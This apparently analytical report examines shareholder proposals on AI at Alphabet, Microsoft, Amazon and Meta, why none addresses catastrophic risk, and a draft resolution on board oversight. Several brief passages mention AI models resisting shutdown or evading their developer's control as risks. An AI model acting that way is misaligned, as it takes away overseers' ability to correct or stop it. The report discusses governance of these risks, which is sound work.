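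The 2026 proposal on government use of Google's cloud stays at the lowest level. The risks described in the request, which Nolan quotes, are surveillance, censorship, profiling and targeting. Some of the campaign for the proposal was broader. In ImpactAlpha's *Google's business is now dependent on AI*, the filers of what appears to be the same proposal say Google has failed to keep its own principle of responsible development, which promises "appropriate human oversight" and systems that "align with user goals". Both phrases also appear in discussions of catastrophic risk. The filers also object that Google dropped its pledges on weapons and on technology that causes overall harm, the second of which would cover a catastrophe.

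The 2024 proposal on weapons at Microsoft comes close to the subject of mass death, but its request concerned only the company's reputation and finances. The Meta proposal in PRI's *Board Oversight of Data Protection Assessment* concerns the company's use of people's chatbot conversations to personalise advertising and content, not the chatbots' capabilities.

### Letters about the developers' listings

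SOC Investment Group goes further than most investors by writing that AI may pose existential risks, but its page only just reaches the third level. SOC attributes this view to the frontier laboratories and mentions existential risks in an opening paragraph alongside lost jobs, surveillance and inequality. The next paragraph turns to long-term returns, and SOC then says its initiatives address "these investment risks".

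SOC's 2027 proposals fall back to the first, because a company could answer them without considering any harm. SOC's November 2026 letter to Nvidia, which makes the chips used to train most frontier models, was about the board's structure and "long-term complacency".

The letters on the SpaceX and Anthropic listings are harder to classify. SOC Investment Group describes them as critiques of the companies' operations and governance, while press coverage connected its September request to Anthropic with safety. A company's operations could include how it trains dangerous models, but SOC does not say so in its summary, so the letters fit only the second level.

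Levine's letter to Anthropic is harder to place at either the third or the fourth level. Of the questions he wanted Anthropic to resolve before it listed, the one about the pace of development comes nearest to a request for action on catastrophic risk, because slower development would leave more time to find and fix dangerous behaviour.

But Levine asked Anthropic to postpone a sale of shares. The company could have waited a year, revised its governance and gone on training models exactly as before. The letter therefore mentions catastrophe in its argument but does not directly ask Anthropic to reduce that risk. His office had earlier warned about "AI itself going rogue" in a report on the city's finances, not in a request to a company.

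The city's pension funds had no vote at Anthropic when Levine wrote, but they own shares in Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta and could file a shareholder proposal at any of them.

### How far the evidence goes

The evidence that nobody has filed a fourth-level proposal is fairly strong for recent ballots and weaker for everything else. Glass Lewis reviewed the AI proposals that went to a vote at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta between 2024 and 2026, and none that it describes concerns catastrophe. It sees investors moving towards concrete questions about capital spending, data, climate commitments and board accountability, but does not list the safety of frontier models among them. Of the six shareholder proposals in Microsoft's 2025 results, two concerned censorship, two human rights, one training data, and one oil and gas.

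Makinde and Lee reviewed a wider set of about 55 AI proposals filed in the United States and Canada in 2024 and 2025. The main themes they found were human rights (the most common, with 14 proposals), misinformation, disclosure and the environment. A lone proposal on catastrophic risk could have fallen outside these themes, but Makinde and Lee specialize in AI stewardship and would probably have mentioned it.

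Searches found no proposals about superintelligence, existential or catastrophic risk, or Google's Frontier Safety Framework. The searches did not cover loss of control, biological weapons or cyberattacks by name, and they could have missed proposals that a full reading of the four companies' proxy statements since 2023 would find. A proposal with a title about something else could also mention catastrophe in one sentence of its supporting statement. The searches are therefore more likely to have missed a third-level proposal than a fourth-level one, whose subject would normally show in its title. Coverage is thinnest for 2023.

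Proposals that never reached a ballot are a larger gap. Glass Lewis does not give the subjects of the seven that Amazon sought to exclude in 2026. They could include a detailed request about how the company tests frontier models, since a company might try to exclude that kind of proposal. Filers also withdraw some proposals after reaching a deal. The AFL-CIO withdrew proposals at Disney and Comcast this way in 2024, but Makinde and Lee report that both were requests for general transparency about AI.

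Apple, IBM, Block, Shopify and Tesla have also received AI proposals, according to Glass Lewis. It also names Walmart, where the subject was the effect of automation on workers, and the Southern Company, where it was the cost of data centres. Anthropic and SpaceX listed too recently for people who bought shares in their offerings to have filed proposals under Rule 14a-8.

SOC's four proposals are the only known filings for 2027, but the season is still open. Alphabet's deadline falls around 25 December 2026, so shareholders still have nearly three weeks to file a proposal on catastrophic risk there.

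## Obstacles to a proposal on catastrophic risk

No filer has publicly explained why its proposals leave out catastrophic risk, so the possible reasons have to be inferred from what filers write, how investors vote and the incentives the rules create.

### Why nobody has asked

Filers usually argue that a problem will cost the company money. In PRI's copy of the 2026 charter proposal at Alphabet, the filers say better governance would reduce "the scale of eventual remedy costs". The investors behind the proposal on Google's handling of user data said in ImpactAlpha that they wanted a report on "operational, reputational, regulatory and legal risks". *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) likewise links investors' expectations on responsible AI to "long-term financial returns and pragmatic value creation".

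Arguing from financial risk to the company leaves out most of the harm a catastrophe would do. A company can't lose more than everything it owns, so a study of the risk to Alphabet would show the same loss whether the disaster that bankrupted it killed a thousand people or a hundred million. Losses from privacy settlements are much smaller, but a shareholder filing a proposal can cite the amounts.

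Shareholders seem to reject purely moral arguments. According to Animal Ask, an animal advocacy group, shareholder campaigns depend on either public support or some benefit to the company. The billionaire Carl Icahn tried to put his own candidates on McDonald's board over the treatment of pregnant pigs, and only about 1% of shareholders backed them. An anonymous investor blamed the defeat on Icahn's failure to mention long-term shareholder value. That is one person's guess, and Icahn was seeking board seats, which is a much bigger request than asking for a report.

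The need for a business case can't be the only obstacle, though. Filers usually argue that an issue poses a risk to the company, and they could say the same of a disaster that would bankrupt it. They can also argue that a company's conduct puts its shareholders' wider portfolios at risk. In 2022, for example, filers asked Meta how its pursuit of its own profit threatened the returns of its diversified shareholders.

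Many filers have a mission to defend particular groups of people, such as warehouse workers, migrants or civilians in a war, which may be why so many AI proposals concern human rights. A worker can describe the software that manages her at Amazon's shareholder meeting, but a disaster that hasn't happened has no victims who could speak there. This may keep filers away from catastrophic risk, but that is conjecture, and a religious mission to protect life would cover future victims too.

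There is some evidence that concrete harms mobilise more people than extinction risk does. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares the largest protest by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, with a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. The protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while the petition collected over 1,800 signatures. But signing a petition is much easier than travelling to a protest, and neither shows how a pension fund would vote.

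Disagreement about probabilities may also discourage filers, because they have no accepted figure to cite. This is conjecture too. Investors file many climate proposals despite large disagreements about future damage, and they can now cite a developer's own warning, in Anthropic's prospectus, about models that resist shutdown.

Better evidence supports the explanation that asset managers avoid contested subjects, but this explains low votes more than missing proposals. The largest index fund managers opposed nearly all the AI proposals in Stewart and Meng's study, yet filers kept submitting them. The possibility of a very low vote is probably a stronger deterrent. If a first proposal on catastrophic risk got less than 5% of the vote, the company could exclude proposals on the subject for three years, so a filer has a reason to wait for more support.

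Finally, people who worry about catastrophe may not think of shareholders as useful allies. *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important*, a research plan from a 2024 training programme for AI safety researchers, says it is unclear how much power investors have over developers' strategy. Its author adds in a comment that the laboratories may have put themselves beyond investors' influence. *Financing Our Final Hour*, by contrast, describes companies and their investors as "key contributors" to man-made global risks. A proposal also needs someone who understands both frontier models and annual meetings, and there may be few such people.

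### Why a diversified fund might care

Investors may have a financial reason to ask about catastrophic risk, even if they have stayed silent mostly out of habit and tactics. Gordon (2022) argues in *Systematic Stewardship* that diversified funds should support, and sometimes propose, shareholder initiatives that reduce market-wide risk, because diversification doesn't protect against it.

*Technology governance shareholder activism* starts from a similar premise, that shareholders should prefer technologies with fewer harmful side effects than executives do. A hypothetical example shows why. All the figures are invented:

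- All listed shares in the world are worth $150 trillion, and a fund owns 1.5% of every company, or $2.25 trillion.
- One AI company is worth $4 trillion, so the fund's stake in it is $60 billion.
- By shortening its safety tests, the company can raise its own value by 5%.
- Doing so adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident that cuts all share prices, including its own, by 20%.

| | Gain from moving faster | Average loss from the added risk | Net result |
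|---|---|---|---|
| The fund | 5% of $60 billion = $3 billion | 1% × 20% × $2.25 trillion = $4.5 billion | Loses $1.5 billion |
| A founder with $200 billion, all in the company | 5% of $200 billion = $10 billion | 1% × 20% × $200 billion = $0.4 billion | Gains $9.6 billion |

A founder and a fund that own shares in the same company face the same risk of an accident, but they should want the company to make opposite decisions. If the company has dual-class shares, the founder outvotes the fund.

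Whether the fund gains or loses depends on how much of its portfolio is in the AI company. The fund's size makes no difference, because 1.5% appears on both sides of the calculation. On these figures, the fund loses if the company makes up less than 4% of its equity portfolio and gains if it makes up more. The ten largest holdings of Norway's fund average about 2% of its equity portfolio. A fund that owns only American shares could well have more than 4% in one of the technology giants, and would then profit, on average, from the riskier decision.

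The example leaves out the main reason to fear a catastrophe, which is that it could kill millions of people. Markets have fallen by 20% many times and recovered, but a pension fund's members would care about those deaths whatever happened to their pensions.

### Three objections

The numbers are guesses, and small changes to them can reverse the conclusion. If shorter tests added half a percentage point to the chance of an accident instead of a full point, the fund would gain $0.75 billion. Nobody can measure the risk that precisely. The example also ignores the benefits of AI to other companies. If the faster release raised the value of the fund's other shares by 0.1%, that would add about $2.2 billion, more than the fund's net loss. The calculation therefore gives a fund reason to ask questions about risk, but not enough reason to demand that a company slow down.

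If one company declines a risk, a rival might take it instead. In the example, the fund gains financially from the company's caution only if that caution removes at least two-thirds of the added danger. If a rival releases a similar model a month later, the caution may remove almost none. The fund would recover some of its loss if it also owned shares in the rival, but nothing if the rival were private. This is a strong objection to asking one company to hold back, but a much weaker one to asking for a report, which costs the company little and gives rivals no obvious advantage.

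The third objection is that the law may not let investors or directors act on this reasoning. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, tested this for directors with a lawsuit that accused Meta's directors of ignoring the damage the company's operations did to its shareholders' other investments (Alexander 2022, *Lawsuit Against Meta Invokes Modern Portfolio Theory To Protect Diversified Shareholders*). McRitchie argued that most of Meta's public shareholders were diversified, so directors who owed duties to "stockholders" had to consider the whole economy.

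Laster (2024), a Delaware judge, dismissed *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that particular company. Laster said that McRitchie had "rediscovered the concept of externalities", meaning costs that a business imposes on others. A company can write a duty to diversified investors into its charter, but at Meta that would need Mark Zuckerberg's votes. Laster also thought that Delaware had little power to force the change, because companies that disliked it could incorporate elsewhere.

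The ruling stops shareholders from compelling a board to protect their portfolios, but it still lets a board choose to do so. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) argues that directors already accommodate diversified investors, for example by avoiding mergers between unrelated businesses, and that courts would normally leave such decisions to them. On this view, how free directors are to limit harm to outsiders depends on whether shareholders acquiesce. A large vote for a report on catastrophic risk could therefore help directors who wanted to delay a model but feared complaints about lost profit.

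The fund's trustees have a separate duty to their members. Gordon thinks reducing market-wide risk serves that duty, but members have different interests. Someone who retires next year would bear some of the cost of slower growth and get less of the protection than someone who retires in 2060. A request for information creates hardly any conflict between them, but a demand to stop training models might create some.

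### A draft proposal

The clause below is an illustration, not a real filing:

> Resolved: Shareholders request that the Board report, at reasonable cost and omitting proprietary information, on how it oversees the risk that the company's most capable AI models could contribute to mass death or escape human control. The report should explain whether the Board can halt the training or release of a model because of this risk, and who outside the company checks the evidence.

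The clause reaches the highest level of coverage because the company could not answer it without addressing catastrophic risk. The company could still comply by admitting that the board has no such power and that there are no outside checks, which would at least inform shareholders.

The table tests the clause against all 13 grounds for exclusion.

| Ground | Threat to the draft |
|---|---|
| Improper under state law | Low at present; the SEC chairman's theory about Delaware would affect all non-binding proposals |
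| Would break the law | None |
| False or misleading | Low, if the supporting argument presents forecasts as forecasts |
| Personal grievance | Low, unless the filer is in a dispute with the company |
| Too small a part of the business | None at a company that depends on AI |
| Beyond the company's power | None; a board can describe its own work |
| Ordinary business | Moderate |
| Interferes with director elections | Low, if the argument doesn't attack individual directors |
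| Conflicts with a company proposal | None, unless the board puts forward its own |
| Already substantially implemented | High |
| Duplicates another proposal | Low, unless somebody files a similar one first |
| Resubmission after a low vote | High at Alphabet and Amazon |
| Specifies a dividend | None |

National Law Review lists ordinary business among the grounds companies cite more often for excluding proposals. In a rule that discussed the term, the SEC traced it to the idea that managers need flexibility in directing "certain core matters". Deciding when to release a product is plainly such a matter. The draft's defence is that mass death is a significant policy issue and that the clause leaves every decision to the company, since it names no test, threshold or deadline for a model.

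Two earlier proposals suggest where the line between excludable and permitted proposals may lie. PRI's *Adopt framework for sustainable AI at Tesla Moters, Inc* records a request for a policy that Tesla's AI and robotics work should "prioritize and primarily support" its sustainable energy mission. Tesla omitted it from the ballot. Ordinary business would have been an obvious ground, but Tesla may have used another. *AI Proxy Wars* (Rinkerman, 2025) notes that Amazon tried in January 2025 to exclude a request for a report on its climate commitments and AI's energy demand. That proposal still reached the ballot.

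The resubmission rule is a less obvious obstacle. Alphabet could say that the draft covers the same subject as SHARE's charter proposal, which it can already exclude until 2030. The filer would reply that SHARE's proposal sought to change a committee's duties and never mentioned catastrophe. Amazon could make a similar argument until 2029, because its shareholders voted twice on board oversight of AI's human rights risks and the second proposal received less than the required 15% support.

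Microsoft looks like the best company to start with. Its shareholders do not appear to have voted on board oversight of AI, each share has one vote, and the company has promised to preserve filing rights through 2027.

A company that excluded the draft proposal would still have to file its reasons with the SEC, and *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* advises companies to consider how publicity about an exclusion could affect scrutiny from investors. Explaining why shareholders should not vote on a proposal about mass death might attract more attention than the vote itself. If the company excluded the proposal anyway, the filer's remedy would be to sue, as six filers did in the 2026 season.

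The clause uses about 70 of the 500 words the rule allows, which leaves about 430 to explain the risk. Filers can currently make a longer case in a notice of exempt solicitation submitted to the SEC, but the SEC (2026) has proposed to end these notices. If it does, filers will have to reach other shareholders through their own websites, the press or private meetings.

The board would probably say that it already does enough. Meta's directors called the 2024 request for a misinformation report "unnecessary", according to Fortune (2024). A proposal can still win support despite a standard objection from the board. Netflix's board described a request for a report on its use of AI as "too vague" and likely to reveal "competitively harmful information", yet the proposal did far better than most on AI, according to Board Agenda's *US shareholder proposals highlight AI fears* (2024).

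### What state law already requires

A company can argue more strongly for catastrophic risk than for most subjects that it has already done what the filer wants, because some states now regulate this risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law's definition of that risk includes a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, for example by assisting with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

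A proposal that only requested a safety framework would therefore be almost pointless at a company the law covers. It would be more useful to ask how much the framework constrains the company.

| Subject | What SB 53 makes the company publish | What shareholders could still ask |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | How it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk | Whether it has ever changed a threshold that a model was about to cross |
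| Outside checks | How it uses third parties, and how far they were involved in assessing each new frontier model | Who chooses and pays them, what they can see, and whether they can publish criticism |
| Decisions to release | How it reviews risks and safeguards before release | Whether the board can stop a release, and whether it has ever done so |
| Governance | Its internal practices for carrying out the framework | What the directors see, and how often |

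This is why the draft includes questions about outside checks and the board's authority. A company might still argue that its framework meets the proposal's main objective. The SEC's *Substantial Implementation, Duplication, and Resubmission of Shareholder Proposals* (2022) suggested a clearer test, based on whether the company had implemented the proposal's "essential elements", but the SEC never adopted it. Under that test, a framework that didn't mention the board would have been weak evidence that the company had implemented the draft, whereas the result under the current rule is harder to predict.

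State law may also resolve some of the remaining questions. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Shareholders would then have less reason to ask whether an outsider checks the company's work, but could still ask what the board did with the findings. Neither a state nor a shareholder proposal can make a board use its power to stop a release.

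### Would a general request do the same job?

Some investors may think a separate proposal on catastrophe is unnecessary because a committee that oversees all of a company's AI risks should already look at the worst ones. Investors who worry about privacy and investors who worry about extinction can also both vote for a general proposal, and neither group has to defend an estimate of how likely the harm is.

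If no committee is clearly responsible for a risk, it may be unclear who should answer questions about it. SHARE complained that Alphabet had no clearly responsible committee for human rights. According to PRI's record, the proposal to Berkshire Hathaway called for a committee that could have met employees, so an engineer worried about a dangerous system could have talked to directors.

But a general mandate depends on the directors to raise catastrophic risk, and they have many lawsuits and regulations to discuss first. The broad wording has also won few votes, both in Trillium's and SHARE's charter proposals at Alphabet and in the one at Berkshire. Even among Alphabet's independent shareholders, SHARE's proposal got less than half as much support as the 2026 request for an outside assessment of misinformation.

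That comparison suggests that a filer should put the question about independent checks before the one about the board. Norway's fund, for example, has opposed the requests on board oversight, but its own view on responsible AI recommends independent checks, so it would find a vote against them harder to explain.
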